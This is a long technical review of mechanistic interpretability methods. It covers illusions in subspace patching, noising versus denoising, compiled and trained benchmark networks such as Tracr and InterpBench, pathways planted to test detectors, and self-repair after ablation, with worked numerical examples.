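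This figure depends on whether the remaining direction is rescaled. It is shorter than 1, and a patch along a direction requires a length of exactly 1. Makelov and colleagues rescale it in their code. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss entirely. The illusory diagonal then also passes the test, because the output depends on only one combination of the three units. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine direction does. The test therefore fails on this network with or without rescaling if all three units count as one layer, but it works if the third unit is a separate route.

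Their broader argument doesn't depend on that calculation. A network spreads information over many neurons, and nothing keeps the resulting activations out of directions that the next layer ignores, so a genuine representation will usually have a component in those directions. Wu and colleagues see the diagonal patch as a discovery about the network. One could equally say that the copying network computes x − x + x, with two copies of the input that cancel and one that doesn't.

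Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this. They accept that in a rotated set of axes the diagonal looks like the genuine direction, and that the MLP in GPT-2 small might contain two signals that cancel. They consider such cancellation unlikely, because signals that are individually strong but cancel almost exactly should be rare. By their argument, such a direction should also exist in every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part. DAS also found an even more effective direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, so the existence of such a direction is weak evidence about what the MLP has learned.

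The two teams also interpret the IOI numbers differently. Wu and colleagues reproduced them, with an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They take the 4% to mean that DAS correctly found nothing in the MLP, and point out that a patch can remove half of a small logit difference without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues reply that four heads write this signal, so one component that shifts half of the logit difference is important even if it can't flip the answer alone. Both teams agree that GPT-2 small doesn't store the position of the names in the MLP. A researcher who relied on the logit difference might have concluded that it does, but requiring a high IIA would have prevented that mistake.

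Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the factual-recall experiment, which trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. This can support only the algorithm "return the source's answer", which fits any model that gives the source's answer. Testing each direction on facts outside its training pair would show whether it represents anything more general.

Measuring whether a component writes the relevant signal on ordinary inputs could help settle whether a direction belongs to the natural mechanism. Makelov and colleagues found that the MLP's output hardly distinguished the two name orders before the patch, but distinguished them strongly afterwards. In the residual stream, the S-inhibition heads do write to the learned direction on ordinary sentences. These results support Makelov and colleagues' reading of the IOI case, although they don't rule out the possibility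 that two signals cancel inside the MLP.

A successful patch may also rely on unusual activity in later layers. To test this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, reran successful interventions while keeping later neurons within the ranges they have on ordinary inputs with the same answer. In four unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended heavily on activity outside those ranges. They then stopped DAS from using the most obvious directions. In Pythia-6.9B, it still succeeded 2,232 times when they excluded one main component of the activations and the direction DAS had originally found, and none of those successes depended on out-of-range activity. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that genuine signals are spread over many directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on a grammar task depended on out-of-range activity.

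These results don't settle the dispute. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues also expect few illusions, rather than the neurons inside an MLP. Liu and Chen's check also misses pathways that use an unusual combination of individually ordinary values. When they planted such pathways in the models, the check detected at most 2.6% of the successes that relied on them.

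### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

Noising a component (corrupting it in a clean run) and denoising it (restoring it in a corrupted run) can give different results. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the difference, called an interaction, measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network:

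noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

Suppose the output is a component's value m times a value b from the rest of the network. In the clean run m = 3 and b = 2, so the output is 6. In the corrupted run both are 1, so the output is 1. Corrupting m in the clean run lowers the output from 6 to 2, an effect of 4. Restoring m in the corrupted run raises it from 1 to 3, an effect of 2. The interaction is 4 − 2 = 2, which equals the change in m times the change in b. If m had been 2 in the clean run, half as far from its corrupted value, the interaction would have been 1.

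The interaction is at most the product of the change in the component, the change in everything that bypasses it, and the greatest curvature of the output between the runs. It is zero if the output responds linearly to the changes. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activations of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

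The choice of prompts therefore affects which heads seem important. The researchers ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation was 0.996 for a grammar task whose prompts differ in one word, and 0.919 for IOI sentences with the two names swapped. It fell to 0.509 when the corrupted IOI sentences used unrelated names, and to 0.15 when they did so in GPT-2 medium.

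Denoising and noising can rank the same head very differently. Restoring one name mover head in a corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did. Corrupting it in a clean run (noising) lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, and the head ranked 12th. All nine heads that help detect the repeated name ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising, because the corrupted sentence has no repeated name to detect.

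Groups of heads also interact. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. No single number describes the other heads' contribution, because it depends on whether the circuit is intact. They shift the logit difference towards the right name by 1.44 when it is, but towards the wrong name by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated.

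Using more similar prompts makes the interaction smaller but can also hide part of the mechanism. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped only the names, all four induction heads in the circuit dropped out of the top 26 under noising. They recommend measuring the interaction and treating a large value as a sign that a component's effect depends on the prompt or on other components. But a small value doesn't show that a patch follows the natural mechanism. For example, the interaction for the diagonal patch is exactly zero because the copying network's output is a linear function of its hidden units.

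## Experiments on networks with a known or planted mechanism

When a causal test gives a surprising result on an ordinary language model, either the test or the explanation may be wrong, and researchers can't check which because they don't know the model's actual mechanism. They can avoid this problem by testing on a network whose mechanism they built in themselves. Some compile a program directly into weights, some train a network to follow a chosen circuit, and some add a pathway to an existing model.

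### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts. An operation that changes the value at each position separately becomes an MLP, and one that selects some positions and averages a value over them becomes an attention head.

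One example program computes, at each position, what fraction of the characters so far are "x". On the input "xacx" it works as follows.

| Step | Part of the network | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this character "x"? | MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions to average over | Attention pattern | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| Fraction so far | Attention head's output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

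Tracr first turns the program into a graph and lists the values each variable can take. It then builds an MLP or an attention head for each operation and places these in layers, so that each part runs after the parts it depends on. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream. Finally, Tracr writes out the weights. The MLPs work as lookup tables or step-by-step approximations of a function. In the attention heads, the selected positions score so much higher than the others that they receive nearly all the attention, split equally among them.

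For the example program, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold the variables in the first and last rows of the table. The network also has an attention layer and an MLP that do nothing, because a transformer has to alternate attention layers with MLPs. Anyone can check whether an explanation of this network is right by comparing it with the program.

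### One connection and two answer keys

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested whether ACDC and two other search methods could recover the correct circuits for this program, which they call X-Proportion, and for another that reverses a list. The circuits they treated as correct had 10 connections for X-Proportion and 15 for the reversal program.

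Miller and colleagues later examined the connection in the X-Proportion key that runs directly from the input to the attention head. The input at each position specifies both the character and its position. The head receives information about which characters are "x" from the MLP, so it uses the direct connection only for the position, which determines where it attends.

Zero ablation of this connection removes the position information, so the head weights all positions equally. On "xacx" it would average over five positions, the four letters and the marker that Tracr puts at the start of every input. Two of the five are "x", so the output would be 2/5 at every position instead of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation.

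In resample ablation, the replacement might come from the input "caxa". The characters differ, but the positions are the same, so the head attends as before and the output doesn't change. By this test, the connection isn't part of the circuit. Mean ablation would give the same result.

Conmy and colleagues had included the connection, which is correct for zero ablation. ACDC recovered both of their circuits perfectly with zero ablation, but the three search methods seemed to miss part of the circuit with resample ablation. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score connections instead of whole components, then reran all three with resample ablation. All three still scored below perfect against the original keys, but they scored perfectly on both programs against keys that listed only the connections needed under resample ablation.

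The circuits found by the methods and the circuit in the answer key were answers to different questions. Even when all the weights are understood, the correct circuit depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task. The disagreement over the re-scored IOI circuit might have come from some unknown part of GPT-2 small, but X-Proportion has no unknown parts that could explain the disagreement.

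### Training a network to hold a chosen circuit

Compiled networks are easier to study than trained networks because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own directions. A search method could do well by exploiting these properties and then fail on a trained network, which is why Lindner and colleagues treat success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

To make the networks more realistic, they also used gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, penalising any change in the layers' outputs. For a sorting program, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original ones. The original network used a separate dimension for each position that a token could move to, while the compressed one seemed to represent the position by the size of a single number.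 Even this restricted training had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by making the mechanism part of the training objective. It builds on interchange intervention training, an earlier method that applies the same interchange to a program and a network, then adjusts the network's weights until the outputs agree. This reverses the interchange test, because the researchers fix the alignment map and train the network to pass.

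The earlier method never intervenes on components that have no counterpart in the program. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 in a single component, but has two others, which add x and −x to the output. The network gives the right answer on every input. Replacing the value of the 3x + 2 component with its value on another input also gives the expected output, because the other two components still cancel. But if the input is 1 and a researcher replaces only the value of the component holding x with its value on the input 4, the output changes from 5 to 8, although that component should have no effect.

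Gupta and colleagues therefore added a third requirement to the training:

- On ordinary inputs, the network has to give the right answer.
- When a component in the circuit takes its value from another input, the output has to match the program's output after the same swap.
- When a component outside the circuit takes its value from another input, the answer has to stay the same.

They made 86 small transformers in this way. In 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program, and in the other, it is a simplified version of the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues described. That last network shows that a transformer can do the IOI task with this circuit, but it provides no evidence that GPT-2 small does.

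The main evaluation covered 16 of the program-based networks. In 11 of them, swapping any component in the circuit changed practically every answer. Swapping a component outside the circuit usually changed none, and never more than 9%. Without the third requirement, many components outside the circuit had large effects. The separation was far weaker in GPT-2 small, where swapping a component of the published IOI circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. This comparison left out the first MLP, which Wang and colleagues hadn't classified. Swapping that MLP changed nearly every answer.

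### Whether the trained networks resemble ordinary ones

To judge how realistic the networks are, Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same tasks. For the X-Proportion task, they measured how far each network's distribution of weights was from the ordinary network's, with 0 meaning identical. The InterpBench network scored 0.16 and the Tracr network 6.87. They also ran ACDC at many settings and measured accuracy after ablating the components it rejected. Over five tasks, the results for the InterpBench networks correlated with those for the ordinary networks at 0.80 on average, compared with 0.57 for the Tracr networks.

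The InterpBench networks are clearly closer to ordinary ones than compiled networks are. But two networks can have the same distribution of weights and still compute their answers in unrelated ways, because the distribution doesn't depend on how the weights are arranged. The InterpBench networks are also tiny, and each does only one task. No benchmark of this kind fully avoids a more general problem, which is that researchers don't know the mechanism of a network that learns freely, but if they force a mechanism on it, they can't be sure that it resembles one a network would learn.

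The dilemma matters for the benchmark's main result, a ranking of five search methods. Gupta and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. ACDC did significantly better than simple attribution patching and two versions of subnetwork probing. It did not differ significantly from a form of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps. In an earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits found by hand, subnetwork probing did about as well as ACDC.

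However, Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until every swap gave the right result. Simple attribution patching and subnetwork probing both rely on gradients, so they may have done badly because of the training method. If so, the ranking wouldn't carry over to ordinary models. This possibility also weakens the claim that a method which fails on InterpBench won't work on large models either.

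### Scoring the true circuit

When the true circuit is known, researchers can run a standard faithfulness test on it and see how it scores. In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues ablated everything outside the true circuit at once. On the 14 tasks where the network chooses among fixed answers, accuracy after mean ablation ranged from 63% to 100%. On X-Proportion, where the output is a fraction between 0 and 1, accuracy was 0% because no output stayed within 0.05 of the original. About 84% stayed within 0.25, but an error of 0.25 is large on that scale.

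A researcher who didn't know the right answer could easily have rejected a correct circuit because of these scores. Mean-ablating one outside component at a time had almost no effect, so the damage came from ablating many together. The training had only swapped outside components one at a time. When training the 69 networks they added later, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random selection of these components together, partly to stop some from acting as backups for others.

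Zero ablation caused problems even with single components. In one network, zeroing a component outside the circuit changed 75% of the answers in the median case. Under the third requirement, such components cannot pass on information about the input, but they can still contribute a constant that later layers depend on. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may therefore not be entirely true, and note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. As with X-Proportion, whether the constant counts as part of the circuit depends on the question being asked.

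Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the better of two circuits at least gets the better faithfulness score. In ten InterpBench networks, they made altered circuits by replacing between one part and 75% of the true circuit with the same number of other parts. For each circuit, they ablated everything outside it and scored how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. Separately, they used resample ablation on new inputs to measure how often the circuit gave the full model's answer. A reversal is a pair in which the circuit with the better score gives fewer matching answers.

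The table shows how often this happened when they compared the true circuit with altered ones on four of the tasks.

| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale a list by its largest number | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse a list | 1.7% | 1.1% | 36.7% |
| Swap neighbouring numbers | 1.1% | 0% | 71.7% |
| Return the last number, then zeros | 5.0% | 15.6% | 77.2% |

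In the zero-ablation reversals on the swapping task, the higher-scoring circuit matched the full model's answers less often than the true circuit did, by 61 percentage points on average. The true circuit matched the full model almost every time, so the circuits that scored above it must have been badly damaged.

Geng and colleagues evaluated every circuit by resample ablation, so part of the last column reflects the score and the evaluation measuring different things, as in the X-Proportion case. Resample ablation is a reasonable standard here because the networks' training defined the circuits through the same kind of swap. The score was wrong less often when it also used resample ablation. Across all pairs of altered circuits in the ten networks, the median loss from a reversal was then about half a percentage point. But the loss was at least five points in 1,138 of the 4,787 reversals,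 so using the same ablation for both doesn't remove the problem.

Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the ablated surroundings, to which one circuit may be more sensitive than another. They selected 100 reversals, some from pretrained language models, that also appeared on new inputs. They then restored some of the full model's signals outside both circuits. In 96 cases, at least one set of restored signals gave the better circuit the better score, on new inputs as well. Many of these sets were large, and restoring 80% of the signals brings any circuit closer to the full model. Restoring about 5% was enough in 60 cases, which is more informative. They tried ten random sets at each size, so some of these successes may be due to chance.

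### Planting a pathway in a real language model

InterpBench uses an artificial network whose mechanism is known with certainty. Liu and Chen instead used real language models (GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B) and added only the hidden pathways they needed to know about. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in total, including some on unmodified models.

The experiments used two tasks, each with two possible answers. In the grammar task, the model continues a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". In the gender task, it continues a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". An intervention succeeds if it changes the model's answer to the one that goes with the other input.

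A planted unit measures how far the input to a later MLP extends along some chosen direction. Its output is

activity = max(0, measurement − threshold)

The threshold is slightly above the highest measurement on any of the task's prompts. If the highest measurement is 4.0 and the threshold is 4.2, the unit is inactive on every prompt and the model behaves exactly as before. A patch that raises the measurement to 5.0 gives the unit an activity of 0.8, which shifts the logit difference between the two answers. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four versions that differ in where the output goes.

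They could also switch the units off, so they could label every intervention exactly. In these invented examples, a positive logit difference means that the answer the patch was meant to produce has the higher logit.

| Pathways on | Pathways off | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | Genuine success |
| 4 | 1 | Success that the pathways dominate, because they supply more than half of the difference |
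| 4 | −1 | Wrong-mechanism success, because the answer flips without the pathways |

### Distance from ordinary activations

Liu and Chen tested whether wrong-mechanism successes can be detected by measuring how far the patched activation lies from ordinary ones. They scored several such measures by the chance that a wrong-mechanism success ranks above another success, with 0.5 again meaning guesswork. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest ordinary activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model and with every type of pathway. A second measure, based on the directions in which nearby activations vary, gave almost the same results. Because these scores are below 0.5, a researcher who used either measure to discard suspicious successes would have tended to discard the other successes before the wrong-mechanism ones.

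Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. This would explain why the nearest-neighbour distance did better than chance when they included failed interventions. Large patches triggered the pathways more often, but many of them didn't produce the intended answer. On the grammar task, the two measures ranged from well below chance to 0.62. A third, which accounts for how much ordinary activations vary in each direction, reached 0.73 on the gender task in GPT-2 small but only 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B.

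### How DAS uses a planted shortcut

DAS learns which direction to patch, so it can find a pathway that a fixed patch would miss. Liu and Chen trained it on models with planted pathways that were visible in single neurons, meaning that at least one neuron leaves its natural range when the pathway is active. In all four models, the planted pathways dominated 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on the gender task, because they were easier to exploit by gradient descent than the model's own mechanism.

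On the grammar task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small, where the natural signal is strong, but 46 to 47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen then prevented DAS from using the main natural directions on the gender task in GPT-2 small. It still succeeded on 12 to 26% of examples, and the pathways dominated every success. So the failure at issue in the dispute over subspace patching can occur in real language models once a suitable pathway exists.

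These percentages don't estimate how often published DAS results are wrong. Liu and Chen chose the number of pathways and made them strong enough that a measurement one standard deviation above the threshold would shift the logit difference by about 3. In a model without such pathways, DAS would be less likely to depart from the natural mechanism.

The planted pathways are more useful for testing a remedy. In GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen penalised DAS when its patches made later MLP activations unlike those on ordinary inputs with the target answer. Grant and colleagues had instead penalised unusual activations at the place where the patch is made. With Liu and Chen's penalty, the share of gender-task successes that the visible pathways dominated fell from at least 98.5% to below 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't help when DAS couldn't use the natural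 directions. The success rate fell, but the pathways still dominated at least 92% of the remaining successes.

### Clamping later neurons to their natural range

Liu and Chen's detector also looks at the later layers. For each later MLP neuron, it records the range of values on ordinary inputs that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end. It then repeats the intervention while forcing every neuron to stay within its range, and measures how much of the logit difference disappears:

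score = (patched − clamped) / typical difference on ordinary inputs

If the patched logit difference is 5, the clamped one is −1 and the typical one is 4, the score is (5 + 1) / 4 = 1.5. Unusual activity in later neurons has therefore added 6 to the logit difference, more than the entire difference of 4 on a typical ordinary input. Using the detector does not require knowing where the pathways are.

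The table compares how well its scores and the nearest-neighbour distance rank wrong-mechanism successes above other successes. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

| Where the planted pathway acts | Nearest-neighbour distance | Clamping |
|---|---|---|
| New neurons that are normally silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 |
| One existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 |
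| 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 |

The first row is an easy test. A new neuron that is silent on every ordinary input has a natural range of zero to zero, so clamping it to that range switches it off, and Liu and Chen also defined the label by switching the pathway off. They treat the first three rows as a sanity check because all three kinds of pathway push individual neurons outside their range, which is what the detector is designed to detect.

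In the last row, each neuron has a value it also takes on ordinary inputs, and only the combination of values is new. The detector did well on these pathways only for the grammar task in GPT-2 small. A variant first moves the later activations towards similar ordinary ones, so it can respond to unusual combinations. This variant scored 0.73 to 0.85 in the Pythia models, but was close to chance on the gender task in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B.

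Results for a single setting can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 setting on a different graphics processor, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and the clamping score from 0.86 to 0.76. The averages over many settings are more reliable.

### How often it happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways can prove that a failure is possible and that a detector would detect it. Researchers have to apply the detector to unaltered models to estimate how often the failure happens. Liu and Chen's figure of at most 0.8% for standard interventions comes from such a test and counts the successes that scored above 1.

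The exception was Qwen2.5-7B when DAS couldn't use the most obvious directions. High scores then appeared on the gender task as well as the grammar task, though less often (12 to 14% of successes instead of about 30%). All of these cases came from patches at the last token, where ordinary DAS produced only 2 in 808. The activity came from neurons that are also active on ordinary inputs, but the patch had driven them beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because no label exists to confirm them and later layers may react to the clamping itself.

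The planted cases help to interpret the detector's low rate of 0.8% for standard interventions. In the modified models, the same cut-off detected 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathways were visible in single neurons. If natural pathways are similar, the true rate for standard interventions is about 1%. This is good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on such pathways, at least in the MLPs at the final position, the only place the detector covers.

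The same cut-off misses nearly all pathways that stay within natural ranges. The best detection rate for them in the planted cases was 2.6%. At that rate, even if 30% of all successes relied on such pathways, a detector would flag only about 0.8% of successes. The results from unmodified models therefore provide almost no evidence about how common these pathways are.

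## Redundant parts and compensation in trained networks

A component can matter even if removing it changes little, because other components may do the same job or change what they contribute. Two hypothetical networks illustrate numerically the disagreement between noising and denoising described earlier. Each has two components, A and B, which both have the value 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. One network outputs the larger of the two values, and the other outputs the smaller.

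| What the experimenter does | Output of the larger-value network | Output of the smaller-value network |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the clean input | 1 | 1 |
| Runs the clean input with A set to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Runs the corrupted input | 0 | 0 |
| Runs the corrupted input with A set to 1 | 1 | 0 |

The larger-value network needs only one of its components and the smaller-value network needs both, so in each network, removing A and restoring A lead to opposite conclusions about A. Adding up the effects of single removals doesn't give the effect of removing both components, which lowers the output by 1 in each network. The sum is 0 in the larger-value network and 2 in the smaller-value one.

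### Causes that a single removal misses

Researchers who intervene on networks usually rely on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes two ways this idea misleads them.

Redundancy can make the counterfactual test miss causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the counterfactual test neither rock broke it. The larger-value network has the same structure. A milder version can arise when either of two neurons alone can push a third most of the way to its maximum, so removing only one has a small effect.

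The case is different if Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have hit a moment later. Mueller compares this to the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, heads that took over part of the IOI task when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers. According to Mueller, ablating components one at a time would find the one that normally performs the task but miss its backup. However, it would find the first component only if the backup is incomplete, because a perfect backup would keep the output unchanged.

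In 2024, Mueller knew of no large language model in which several components were active at once and each was enough on its own. More often, the effects of components add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. The three connections that Chen and colleagues later studied in GPT-2 small come closer to full redundancy, since the model kept almost all its accuracy when any one was removed but lost most of it when any two were. But accuracy depends only on which name scores higher, so removing one connection could have changed the scores by too little to affect it.

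The other problem is that effects don't always chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder didn't cause the survival, because the hiker would have been fine without it. A network can behave similarly. Suppose component A has the value 5, B copies A, D outputs the negative of A, and the final output is 10 + B + D = 10. A controls B, and removing B lowers the output to 5. But removing A leaves the output at 10, because B and D both go to zero.

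A search that keeps only components with a large effect on the final output can leave out the steps that produce an important intermediate value. In Mueller's example from Pythia-70M, a published circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature that promotes the next item, but no earlier features that accounted for its activation. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new circuit had features for particular numbers in the first layer, sequences of numbers in the second, and increasing sequences in the third.

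Mueller recommends activating inactive components as well as removing active ones. This would find both components of the larger-value network, but only removing them together would reveal that they are redundant.

### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Patching and ablation can give different results even when components don't interact. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised network in which each component adds an amount to a single score, and the sign of the score determines the network's answer. A patch copies a component's value from a run on one input (the donor) into a run on another (the receiver). An ablation removes the component's contribution by editing the network's weights.

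change from patching = the component's weight in the score × (its value on the donor − its value on the receiver)

change from ablation = − the component's weight in the score × its value on the receiver

Patching measures how much a component's value differs between two inputs, while ablation measures how much the component contributes on one of them. Either effect can be large while the other is small. For example, a component whose value is 100 on one input and 101 on the other has a large effect when ablated and a tiny one when patched.

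Khemais also constructs a case in which patching any one component flips the answer but ablating any one does not. Each of three components adds −0.5 to the score on the receiver and 1 on the donor, and the rest of the network adds 0.5. The receiver's score is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. Patching one component raises it by 1.5, to 0.5, so the answer flips. Ablating one raises it by only 0.5, to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Nothing in this network responds to the loss of a component, but someone who ran both tests might conclude that the network had repaired itself after the ablation.

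The theorem applies to ablations that delete a contribution. Resample ablation with a value from the donor is a patch, so the disagreement disappears in that case. The proof also assumes that removing one component leaves the others unchanged, but in a real transformer, removing an attention head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. When Khemais tested small trained transformers, the idealised model predicted the edited network less accurately as this interaction grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations.

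### How much later layers compensate

Trained language models change what they compute after an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. For each prompt, they measured in two ways how important each layer was to the model's most likely next token. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the token's logit. The total effect is how far the logit falls when they ablate the layer and let everything after it respond. They used resample ablation, with replacement activations from 15 other prompts.

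McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation can also remove information that later layers use. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, and the attention heads in layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The general term is self-repair, which means that a behaviour partly recovers after an ablation because later components contribute differently.

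Some of the recovery came instead from late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict. When an ablation reduced that logit, these MLPs lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues use two equations to distinguish the possibilities. In both, the output is a component's value x plus the response of a later component.

- In erasure, the later component always outputs −x. The output is 0 whether or not the first component is present.
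- In self-repair, the later component outputs 0 while x is intact and supplies the missing value when x is gone. The output is then always x's normal value.

Ablating the first component has no effect in either case, but only in self-repair does the network still produce the signal.

In the middle layers, the two kinds of response together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a straight-line fit explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLPs that suppressed the answer less. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn backups because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

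### Two sources of repair on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead ablated single attention heads in several model families, using text from a general training set. They define repair as the part of a head's direct effect that is not lost when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3.

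Many heads in later layers showed repair on average, but the repair was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it was larger than the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation and identified two things that contribute to it.

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) can partly offset the effect of removing a head. It divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length before the model computes its logits. A head that supports the answer often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If LayerNorm scales up the remaining 9.5 by 2%,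 the logit becomes 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no later component has done anything differently.

This explains why Rushing and Nanda saw repair even after ablating heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where only normalisation follows. They estimate normalisation's share at around 30%, but are inconsistent about whether this is a share of the head's direct effect or of the repair, and they treat it as a rough indication. The effect of normalisation also depends on the type of ablation. Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effect, normalisation amplified the rest of the stream on 91% after resample ablation and on all of them after zero ablation.

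The other source of compensation is individual MLP neurons that partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most effective neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most effective on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

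Rushing and Nanda also propose a more speculative reason for backup heads: many layers may each reduce whatever error remains in the current prediction, so a later head does a job only if an earlier one hasn't. In support, they gave the backup name movers the input that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began to copy names. But induction heads didn't seem to have backups.

### Ablation as a dose

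Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this compensation occurs because later components already oppose the signal in the intact model. In their account, the ablation removes what those components were opposing, rather than causing them to react to damage.

A single ablation can't distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

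They express every intervention on the core as a dose:

dose = (new value − midpoint) / (original value − midpoint)

The midpoint lies halfway between the neuron's values on the two partner statements. Suppose a neuron has the value 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 5. If its average over all statements is 6, the common interventions have these doses:

| Intervention on the true statement | New value | Dose |
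|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 |
| Mean ablation | 6 | 0.33 |
| Midpoint | 5 | 0 |
| Value from the false partner | 2 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1.67 |

Only the midpoint removes the difference between true and false. In this example, mean ablation leaves a third of the signal in place, and zero ablation pushes the neuron past its value on the false statement. The dose also varies between pairs. If the neuron's values were 5.2 and 4.8, the same mean ablation would give a dose of 5. A researcher who uses a standard ablation therefore doesn't choose the dose.

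Next, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict at each dose. They replaced its value with the one it has on the partner statement, keeping the core at the chosen dose in both runs, and recorded how far the score for the right verdict fell. Between doses of 1 and −1, the results roughly followed a straight line:

E = own + gain × dose

E is the component's contribution, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and the gain is how strongly the component responds to the core. One neuron in Mistral-7B has an own value of −0.39 and a gain of −0.40. Its contribution in the intact model is −0.79, which counts against the right verdict. The contribution is −0.39 at a dose of 0 and almost zero at a dose of −1. An experimenter who compared only the runs before and after ablation would see the contribution rise and might call it repair, but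 the neuron is only counting less against the right verdict.

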